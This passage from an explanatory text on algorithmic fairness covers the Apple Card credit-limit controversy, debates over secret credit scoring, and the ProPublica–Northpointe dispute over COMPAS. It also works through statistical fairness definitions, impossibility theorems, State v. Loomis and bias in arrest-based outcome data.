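American credit rules go slightly beyond this. A note in *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) lists other information that credit scoring systems may not use, including the likelihood that an applicant will have children and whether she has a telephone listing. Regulators banned the use of telephone listings because directories usually listed married couples under the husband's name, which made a listing a proxy for sex.

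Now suppose that 1,000 couples apply to Anna and Ben's lender. In 700 of them the husband has five accounts and the wife one, and in the other 300 it is the other way round. The average limits are

husbands: 0.7 × $16,000 + 0.3 × $4,000 = $12,400

wives: 0.7 × $4,000 + 0.3 × $16,000 = $7,600

Wives get $4,800 less on average. The gap disappears if an investigator compares only people with the same number of accounts, because everyone with one account gets $4,000 and everyone with five gets $16,000. A formula that ignores sex will always pass a test that compares only people who match on everything the formula uses, even if its results differ greatly between women and men.

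The Department's finding about "equivalent credit characteristics" therefore answers a narrower question than the public was asking. If the regression held equal all the bank's inputs, it could show that the bank did not penalise women for being women, but not whether the inputs themselves put women at an unjustified disadvantage. A disparate-impact inquiry would normally ask the second question too. (The federal consumer finance regulator moved in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from its credit rules.)

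Repayment records would help to answer it. Suppose 2% of the women and 5% of the men with a $4,000 limit fail to repay. Those women are then safer customers than the men, and the formula underrates them. The same kind of comparison exposed the fault in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. The Apple Card was only three months old when the complaints began, so this kind of test would have needed later data.

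### Secrecy and what it hides

Hansson suggested that the bank used a "black box" algorithm. The law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had already written an article about the problem, and Pasquale had followed it with a book. In the article, they used credit scoring as their main example of the "scored society," in which companies rate people as borrowers, employees, tenants and customers by methods those people cannot see.

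Americans have had the right since 1970 to inspect their credit history and dispute mistakes in it. But the credit bureaus that collect these histories do not have to reveal how they convert a history into a score. They must disclose up to four key factors in the score, such as "too many revolving accounts", which Citron and Pasquale point out is common even among people with high scores. Nobody tells a borrower how much each factor mattered, or whether using 15% of her credit limit is better than using 25%.

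Citron and Pasquale also argue that the scores are arbitrary. They cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main bureaus, on a scale that typically runs from 300 to 850. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the bureaus hold different information about the same person, so even sensible formulas will produce different scores. Still, the interest a borrower pays may depend on which bureau her lender uses.

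Their third charge is that scores harm women and minorities. Most of their evidence concerns race and income. The insurer Allstate, for example, settled a lawsuit over a credit scoring procedure that allegedly discriminated against about five million Black and Hispanic customers, and agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future models. The evidence about women is mainly testimony from a fair-housing organisation, and the writers concede that nobody could be certain without access to the code and data.

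A low score can also help cause the default it predicts. Someone who borrows $10,000 owes $800 in interest in the first year at 8%, or $2,400 at 24%. If she has $1,500 a year to spare, she can pay the interest at 8% but not at 24%. If a lender charges her 24% because of a low score, she may default, which will appear to confirm the score and will count against her the next time she borrows.

Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, describes three ways companies keep outsiders from understanding what they do. Real secrecy is a physical or technical barrier, such as a password. Legal secrecy is an obligation to keep quiet, which companies can impose through employment contracts and defend through trade secret law. Obfuscation is an attempt to hide something after secrecy has failed, for instance by answering a request for information with 30 million pages. Pasquale compares the result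 to a one-way mirror, because companies know a great deal about their customers, who know almost nothing about how the companies use that information.

Secrecy protects discrimination even if nobody meant to hide it. A woman who gets a low credit limit doesn't know what a similar man got, so she has no reason to complain. If she does complain, she can't identify the input responsible, so she can't argue that the lender had no good reason to use it. Citron and Pasquale found that lawsuits under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act were rare, and thought that litigation usually cost more than a borrower could hope to win. The Apple Card investigation began only because some of the people affected were married to each other and one of them had helped found Apple.

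The Apple Card involved the first two kinds of secrecy. Customers had no access to the bank's model and no right to an explanation of a low limit. There is no sign of obfuscation, and the agent who could not explain the limits probably knew no more than the customer.

### The remedies Citron and Pasquale proposed

Citron and Pasquale wanted private scoring to follow the values of due process, the American legal tradition that obliges the government to tell people the case against them and hear their answer. They divided scoring into four stages: collecting data, calculating a score, passing it on and using it. They argued that people should be able to inspect and correct the data, and that companies should notify them when sharing a score with somebody else. They also wanted companies that score people for jobs, insurance or health care to be licensed and audited.

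For the calculation itself, they wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to have access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. Typically twice a year, its experts would run invented cases through each system to look for patterns connected with sex, race and other protected attributes. The FTC had already brought a relevant case in 2008, when it accused the card company CompuCredit of cutting customers' credit according to an undisclosed model that penalised them for using their cards to pay for things like personal counselling.

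Two of the proposals would help individuals directly. Scoring systems would keep an audit trail, a permanent record of the inferences behind each score, so that people could challenge mistakes. Borrowers could also use software to see how a change would affect their score. Someone with an overdue bill could find out whether waiting another month would lower her score by five points or 100, and decide whether to take out an expensive loan to pay the bill sooner.

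Credit bureaus usually object that borrowers would manipulate a formula they could see. Citron and Pasquale partly agree. If everyone knew that four credit accounts was the ideal number, people desperate for a loan would arrange to have four, and the number would no longer identify good borrowers. But they answer that most signs of good credit, such as years of punctual payments, are hard to fake, and that the objection gives no reason to keep the formula from a regulator.

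### Chander's objection

Anupam Chander's main argument in *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017), a review of Pasquale's book, is that a regulator who reads a formula may still miss the discrimination. He thinks programmers are unlikely to discriminate deliberately, because they would have to write the discrimination down where colleagues could find it and a court could later use it. The greater danger is a neutral formula that learns from and is applied to data from a society that already discriminates. Publishing such a formula might even help the company, which could show that the formula contains nothing about race or sex.

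Chander's history of the federal sentencing guidelines gives an example of a public rule whose effect on Black defendants became clear only in practice. Congress created a commission in 1984 to write the guidelines, partly because judges with wide discretion were suspected of treating minorities more harshly. The guidelines were detailed and eventually ran to some 600 pages. They treated crack cocaine, which was more common among Black users, far more severely than powder cocaine, which was more common among white users.

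Chander therefore calls for "a transparency of inputs and results". Investigators should look at the data that go into a system and check whether women or Black people get worse results than others with the same relevant characteristics. They can do this even if the formula is secret or too complicated for its designers to understand. If the results are discriminatory, the company should redesign the system with race and sex in mind, which Chander calls algorithmic affirmative action. One of his examples is Uber, whose drivers don't see a passenger's photo or destination until they have accepted the trip.

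The argument about programmers applies best to rules that people write by hand. Amazon's models learned to penalize the word "women's" from old résumés, without anyone having to write that rule. This strengthens Chander's main point, because reading the training code would not have revealed the penalty.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from using sex to set credit terms, so a lender could not give women extra points to make up for thin credit records. It would be legally safer to compare several formulas that ignore sex and choose one that predicts repayment about as well as the others but with a smaller gap between women and men. To measure that gap, the lender would still need to know which applicants are women.

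In *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014), Tal Zarsky replied to the earlier article by examining how scoring might discriminate. He concluded that scoring raises many such concerns but should not be abandoned, because a well-run system might even serve the aims of anti-discrimination law. The history of lending supports this up to a point. A loan officer in 1970 could turn a woman down on intuition, while a scoring formula at least applies the same arithmetic to everyone. Chander cites an experiment in which mortgage lenders answered emails from people with African American-sounding names as if their credit scores were 71 points lower.

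### What Pasquale can answer

Chander acknowledges that Pasquale's position is more careful than a demand to publish every formula. Pasquale repeatedly says that transparency is not enough, because companies can respond to disclosure rules by making their products more complicated. He treats disclosure as a step towards "intelligibility", meaning that independent reviewers can understand what a company is doing. He also suggests that some financial transactions too complex to explain should perhaps not be allowed.

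He also replies, persuasively, that companies keep their inputs and results as secret as their formulas, so Chander's test depends on opening the black box too. Results alone often can't show what caused a gap or how to fix it. If women get lower limits, the remedy depends on whether the lender gives too much weight to mortgages, receives incomplete records from a credit bureau, or has a good reason for the whole difference.

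A test of group results does little to help an individual whose record is wrong. A 2013 FTC study cited in the New York report found that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. If these errors affected women and men equally, a comparison of the two groups would show no difference, but each person affected would still need to see their own record and have it corrected. Citron and Pasquale's case against secret scoring covers wrong and arbitrary scores as well as discriminatory ones.

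### The Apple Card by both standards

By Citron and Pasquale's standard, the case was a partial success. A regulator got access to a secret system, tested it and made the bank explain individual decisions, much as they had proposed. Customers got no such access until they complained in public. The bank was largely to blame for their confusion, because it could explain its decisions but had not arranged to share the explanations.

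By Chander's standard, the Department asked the right kind of question and the bank passed. But that standard compares people with the same "relevant characteristics", and someone has to decide which characteristics are relevant. Anna and Ben's lender is fair if the number of accounts in a person's own name counts as relevant, but unfair to Anna if what matters is whether the household pays its debts. To settle this, an investigator needs to know what the formula uses and why, not just its results.

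Goldman Sachs probably did not discriminate against women in the sense that Hansson first alleged. It remains unknown whether the card gave women less credit than they deserved, and the Department could have reduced this uncertainty by publishing average limits for women and men before and after adjusting for each characteristic. The people who complained were also unusual in that most had good credit elsewhere, and the report warned that its finding did not mean that access to credit was equal. It noted, for instance, that payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, often report customers who fail to pay but not those who pay on time. Poorer borrowers can therefore damage their credit records with these loans but can't improve them.

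### Looking for bias without knowing anyone's sex

Goldman Sachs tried to reassure people by saying it did not know applicants' sex, but a lender without that information can't easily check whether it treats women worse. American rules generally forbid lenders to ask for it. Mortgages are a notable exception, and lenders must request applicants' sex, race and ethnicity so that regulators can look for discrimination. Lenders may also collect such information to test themselves, under certain conditions. For an ordinary credit card, the bank usually has only a name and address from which to infer these traits.

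Testers therefore guess each applicant's gender or race. They can look up a first name in birth records and treat the applicant as a woman if most people with that name are female. For race, they commonly combine the surname with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. These guesses are wrong for some people, which distorts the results.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, with equal numbers of each, and the tester misclassifies one person in ten at random. The supposed women then include 10% men, and their approval rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%. The supposed men have a rate of 59%. The measured gap is eight percentage points instead of ten. In general, if a share *e* of each group is misclassified,

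measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2*e*)

With an error rate of 5%, the tester would still find nine-tenths of the gap. So if the Department inferred the sex of 400,000 Apple Card applicants from their names, random errors are unlikely to have hidden a large difference. Errors that are not random are a bigger problem. For example, the records may lack names from some immigrant communities, and a tester who drops applicants with those names will miss any discrimination against the women among them. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If a tester infers race from the neighbourhood, poor white applicants in mostly Black areas will count as Black, and their low incomes will make the racial gap look larger.

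European law treats the problem differently. The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment software. They may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must limit access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

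Sex is not one of the special categories, so a European lender that wants to compare its treatment of women and men does not need the exception, only an ordinary legal basis for handling personal data. The AI Act does make a difference when the lender tests for discrimination by ethnic origin or disability, or against women of a particular ethnic group.

### Rights to see and contest a score

Europe has gone furthest in turning Citron and Pasquale's remedies for individuals into law. The GDPR gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it was unclear whether this covered a company that only calculates a score and leaves the decision to a bank. The question reached the EU Court of Justice in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA cited trade secrecy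 when it declined to explain how it weighted the information.

In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could claim it had decided nothing, and the bank could claim it didn't know how the score was calculated. An automated decision of this kind is lawful only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or a specific law. If a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result.

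A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

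This is close to the software Citron and Pasquale imagined for borrowers, and it avoids Chander's complaint about publishing formulas that nobody can understand. Anna would have learned that four more accounts in her own name would have raised her limit to $16,000. She would still not have known that wives got $4,800 less than husbands on average, because finding that gap requires collecting the results for many people.

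American plaintiffs are trying to win similar rights under the 1970 law on credit reports. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a company whose software helps large employers rank candidates. They allege that, without applicants' knowledge, Eightfold gathers information about them and scores their likely fit for a job from zero to five. The law's definition of a "consumer report" extends beyond credit to include information about a person's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies to help an employer decide whether to hire her. If Eightfold's scores fit this definition, applicants would be entitled to know about the reports, see them and dispute mistakes. Eightfold has denied collecting data from social media and says it uses information that candidates share or its customers provide.

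After the Amazon story, critics pointed out that applicants might never learn that an employer had used such software. A victory for Kistler and Bhaumik would address that problem. But the 1970 law has the same gap that Citron and Pasquale identified in credit scoring. It lets people correct the facts in a report but doesn't require the company to reveal how it turned those facts into a score. A woman could fix a wrong date of employment and still not find out that the software had lowered her score for a year at home with a baby.

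## The COMPAS risk score and the statistical definitions of fairness

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a score that American courts and prison authorities use to estimate how likely somebody is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), keeps the formula secret. ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of thousands of defendants, and found out what those people did afterwards. Chander later called for this kind of test, but ProPublica and Northpointe drew opposite conclusions from the same figures.

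### ProPublica's study of Broward County

Most people booked into jail in Broward County answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The software combines their answers with their criminal records to score each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It does not use race as an input. Northpointe, the developer, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

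ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For the main comparison they used 7,214 people with two years of records, and treated every medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are the results for Black and white defendants:

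| | Flagged (medium or high) | Not flagged (low) |
|---|---|---|
| **Black, reoffended** | 1,369 | 532 |
| **Black, did not reoffend** | 805 | 990 |
| **White, reoffended** | 505 | 461 |
| **White, did not reoffend** | 349 | 1,139 |

The predictions were right for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

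In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica's data exaggerate how often defendants reoffended. ProPublica should have dropped everyone without a full two-year follow-up, but it kept some of those who had reoffended. This has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because ProPublica calculated the first only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

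ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar criminal histories and later behaviour. This is weaker evidence because ProPublica's statistical model sorted ages into only three bands. Age was the best predictor of a high score, so age differences within the bands could account for part of the gap.

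### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe objected to some of ProPublica's samples, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended them as the most complete data each method could use. Northpointe's more important objection was that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness. In its view, a score is fair if people who receive it are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended, a small difference. Reoffending rates were also similar for Black and white defendants with the same score. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper that argues against judging fairness by false positive rates, quotes the company's claim that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race".

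Both calculations are correct. ProPublica took the people who did not reoffend and calculated what share COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe took the flagged people and calculated what share reoffended. ProPublica's figure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is the chance that COMPAS will wrongly flag him. Northpointe's matters to a judge, who knows the score but not yet whether the defendant will reoffend.

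### Five definitions

Researchers have since defined these positions, and several others, exactly. Let A be a person's group, D = 1 if the system flags the person, and Y = 1 if the person turns out to have the predicted outcome. Then P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

**Demographic parity** requires this share to be equal in every group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

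COMPAS does not meet this definition, because it flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks the definition suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. The definition can be checked without knowing the outcomes, which helps when the records are unreliable. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it rules out even a perfect predictor if base rates differ. A court that knew exactly who would reoffend would have to jail some people who would not, or release some who would, to make the shares equal. The definition also permits careless selection in one group, as when the insurer chose women by drawing lots.

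Hardt and his co-authors proposed **equalized odds** instead. It compares people who turned out the same way:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates (the case y = 0) and equal false negative rates (y = 1). ProPublica in effect complained that COMPAS violates this criterion. A perfect predictor always passes, and a developer can't pass by predicting well for the majority alone, which gives companies a reason to collect better data on everybody else. The main weakness is that the test treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. Hardt and colleagues also point out that no test using only groups, predictions and outcomes can distinguish two systems that produce identical statistics for different reasons, even if only one of the reasons is acceptable. For example, one system might rely on a licence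 the law requires, and the other on a licence an employer demands out of habit.

**Equal opportunity**, their weaker version, applies only to people with the desirable outcome. If Y = 1 means that a borrower would repay and D = 1 means that she gets the loan, it requires

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal opportunity requires that women who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval as men who would repay. COMPAS predicts reoffending, an undesirable outcome, so there the rule requires equal false positive rates, which protects people who would not reoffend. Equal opportunity is easier to meet than equalized odds and usually reduces accuracy less. But it does not limit unequal treatment of people who would default, so a lender could approve all the men in that group and none of the women.

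Northpointe's preferred standard was **predictive parity**, which reverses the order of the condition:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If PPVs are equal across groups, a judge can read "high risk" the same way for every defendant. However, the system can still wrongly flag many people in one group, as long as it correctly flags enough others in that group.

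**Calibration** applies the same idea to each score S instead of to a single cut-off:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

Without calibration, officials have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that scores applicants only by ZIP code. Suppose 20% of borrowers default in a mostly Black area and 5% in a mostly white one, and within each area the default rate is the same for both races. The scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse everyone in the first area, including people whose incomes and credit histories would have shown they were safe borrowers.

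*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns against using calibration and predictive parity interchangeably. A system can violate predictive parity even when its scores are calibrated in each group. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of people with a medium score and 90% of people with a high score reoffend. If the system flags 100 people at each level in one group, its PPV there is 75%. If it flags 150 people at the medium level and 50 at the high level in the other group, its PPV there is 67.5%.

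All five definitions compare groups. Other definitions require that similar individuals get similar results, or that a person's result would have been the same had their sex been different. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), the expanded journal version of the 2018 paper, divides all these definitions into those that limit disparities in the results and those that limit the influence of protected characteristics.

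### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Northpointe could not have fixed the disparity in false positive rates without changing something else about the score. Chouldechova showed this with an equation that relates the error rates to the base rate.

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. There are p × N people with the outcome, and the system flags all of them except the share it misses:

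true positives = p × N × (1 − FNR)

Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives, so

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome. Substituting the first two lines gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This holds for any method of sorting people into two categories, including a judge's intuition.

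Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 25%. The system has a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Would reoffend** | 500 | 250 |
| **Correctly flagged (70% of these)** | 350 | 175 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 150 | 75 |
| **PPV** | 350 / 500 = 70% | 175 / 250 = 70% |
| **Would not reoffend** | 500 | 750 |
| **False positive rate** | 150 / 500 = 30% | 75 / 750 = 10% |

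A harmless person is three times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in Group 2, although the system treats both groups identically by Northpointe's standard.

In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. That difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The rest of the gap comes from the lower false negative rate for Black defendants, partly offset by their slightly higher PPV.

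Chouldechova lists three ways to adjust such a system, each with a trade-off. One accepts unequal false positive rates, as in the table. Another equalises the false positive rates and keeps the PPVs equal, which makes the false negative rates diverge. To lower Group 1's false positive rate to 10% this way, the system could wrongly flag only 50 people and correctly flag only about 117, so it would miss 77% of those who reoffend. With COMPAS, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

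The remaining choice is to give up predictive parity. Both groups could have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, but then 78% of the flagged people in Group 1 would reoffend, compared with only 54% in Group 2. Chouldechova thinks this may be best in some cases. A court can equalize the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, which means openly treating people with the same score differently.

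The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the PPV is 100% in both groups, because nobody is then wrongly flagged. Such a system could still miss 30% of reoffenders in each group.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that giving judges the scores without a cut-off doesn't remove the conflict between fairness definitions. They treated scores as probabilities and set three conditions. The first is a strict form of calibration: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 must have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The other two are balance conditions, which adapt equalized odds to scores. People with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it.

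The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This holds even if the scoring method uses the exact frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. It also holds however the method sorts people, even partly at random. The facts can include a person's sex or race, so adding these as inputs would not remove the conflict. Real systems have less information than this, which makes the conditions harder to meet.

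A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

For a base rate of 50% this simplifies to x + y = 1, and for 25% to 3x + y = 1. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If both groups have a base rate of 50%, there is only one equation, so other solutions exist. The simplest is to give everybody a score of 0.5, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help a judge tell who is more likely to reoffend.

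Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score cannot even approximately meet all three conditions unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) used a calibrated score and two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives at every cut-off the two groups could share.

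### Women, men and the same score

COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, but in Broward County it was not calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of the men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

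The county used a version of COMPAS that ignored sex, although Northpointe also offered a version for women. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a formula that gives both the same points for the same record overstates women's risk and understates men's. If a judge detained everyone who scored 7 or more, she would jail women who were no more likely to reoffend than men she released with a score of 5.

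Other analyses of the same data had similar results. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) found that the errors about women were concentrated at high scores and the errors about men at low scores. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova's regression found that a woman's odds of a medium or high score were about a third higher than those of a man of the same race and age, with the same number of prior offences and an equally serious charge. The tool that federal probation officers use has a similar problem. According to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, a 2016 study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found that this tool predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated how often women would reoffend.

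The risk scores used in Broward County put women at a disadvantage by not taking sex into account, although Goldman Sachs had cited not knowing applicants' sex as a defence. Corbett-Davies and Goel go as far as to say that a court that detains people on the basis of such scores discriminates against women, because it could detain fewer of them without reducing public safety.

The remedy is to include sex in the formula or use separate formulas for men and women. But then a man and a woman with identical records get different scores because of their sex, which looks like disparate treatment of the man.

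### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when he refused probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis argued on appeal that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process because the formula was secret and he could not check it, the score described groups instead of him, and it took his sex into account.

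In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It accepted that men reoffend more often than women and reasoned that a tool that ignored this difference would misclassify both. The court therefore held that using sex promoted accuracy, which "inures to the benefit of the justice system including defendants". It added that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

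The Broward figures support the court's premise, but the court's reasoning has gaps. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. The court did not settle the question, although its argument depends on the answer. Ranking people within their own sex does not make men's and women's scores comparable, because the riskiest tenth of each would get a 10 even if the women reoffended much less often.

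An argument from accuracy would also allow courts to use race wherever race improved a prediction. Under the US constitutional doctrine of equal protection, it is hard for governments to classify people by sex even when the statistics are sound. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which Loomis cited, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though the state presented evidence about young men's drinking. Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, however, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether the use of sex in COMPAS violates equal protection.

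The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether somebody can live safely in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn them that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies have found racial disparities, that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

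These limits are hard to enforce. The judge had told Loomis that he was ruling out probation partly because of "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this.

### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the impossibility results but think most of the conflicting definitions are poor measures of fairness, with error rates the clearest example. They therefore do not see the conflict as a hard choice between desirable goals.

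If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining somebody does harm, a court should detain everyone whose risk is at least 50%. Applying this cut-off to everybody holds them all to the same standard. A group's false positive rate then depends on how its members' risks are spread above and below the cut-off. A group with a higher base rate will usually have a higher false positive rate, even if every estimate of risk is right.

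They also point out that a change in the false positive rate can mislead. In Group 1 of the worked example, the system wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who would not reoffend. Suppose the police now start arresting members of this group for minor drug offences, and bring in another 250 people who pose no danger and whom the court releases. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20% (150 of 750). By this measure the system has become fairer to Group 1, although the only change is that the police have arrested more of its members.

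Equalising the rates can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent crime in the Broward data and assumed that the right cut-off was 25%. To equalise false positive rates most efficiently, the county would need cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text reverses these numbers, which contradicts its own explanation.) The county would then jail white defendants it considers safe enough to release. It would also release Black defendants it considers too dangerous, and their victims would mostly live in Black neighbourhoods. The county could also equalise the rates by making its predictions for Black defendants worse, until the predictions were barely better than chance.

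This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates, including those in ProPublica's headline finding, as proof of discrimination, but a weaker argument for ignoring them. Chouldechova calculates how the gap affects people who do not reoffend. If a flag adds a fixed amount to a person's penalty, the average penalties of the two groups differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. At the Broward rates, if a flag added 12 months in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend on average 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants who would not reoffend. This difference would exist even if nobody discriminated against them, and a legislature could reasonably decide that it is too large.

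The single cut-off also rests on the assumption that detention harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do society more harm, which could justify separate cut-offs. Their whole argument also depends on accurate estimates of risk.

### Arrests are not crimes

COMPAS studies use arrests to measure reoffending because nobody has a record of every crime. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many of the people in the table who "did not reoffend" may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the difference distorts every measure that uses the outcome, including ProPublica's and Northpointe's.

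Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and police arrest 300 of them in the first group and 200 in the second. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would flag those 300 and 200 people, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. It would have no false positives or false negatives, and it would pass every test in this section except demographic parity.

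*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) objects to both sides of the COMPAS dispute that the outcome data may itself be biased, for example if police too readily decide that members of minorities have violated their parole. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) concludes more generally that equal error rates and calibration are the wrong criteria if group membership unfairly affects the outcome. Predicting the outcome perfectly would satisfy both criteria and preserve the unfairness.

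The size of the distortion depends on the crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that Black and white people who commit the same offence face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. They say arrests for violence are probably more reliable, so they recommend predicting violent crime. The base rates still differed in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. Biased policing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the data can't show how much it does explain.

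The same doubt applies to the comparison of women with men. If police are less inclined to arrest women, COMPAS overstates women's risk by less than the figures suggest. But arrest practices would have to differ greatly between women and men to explain the whole difference of nearly 14 percentage points among people rated high risk.

### Choosing between the definitions

No theorem can determine which definition of fairness to use, because the definitions protect people from different harms. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore treats the choice as a moral one.

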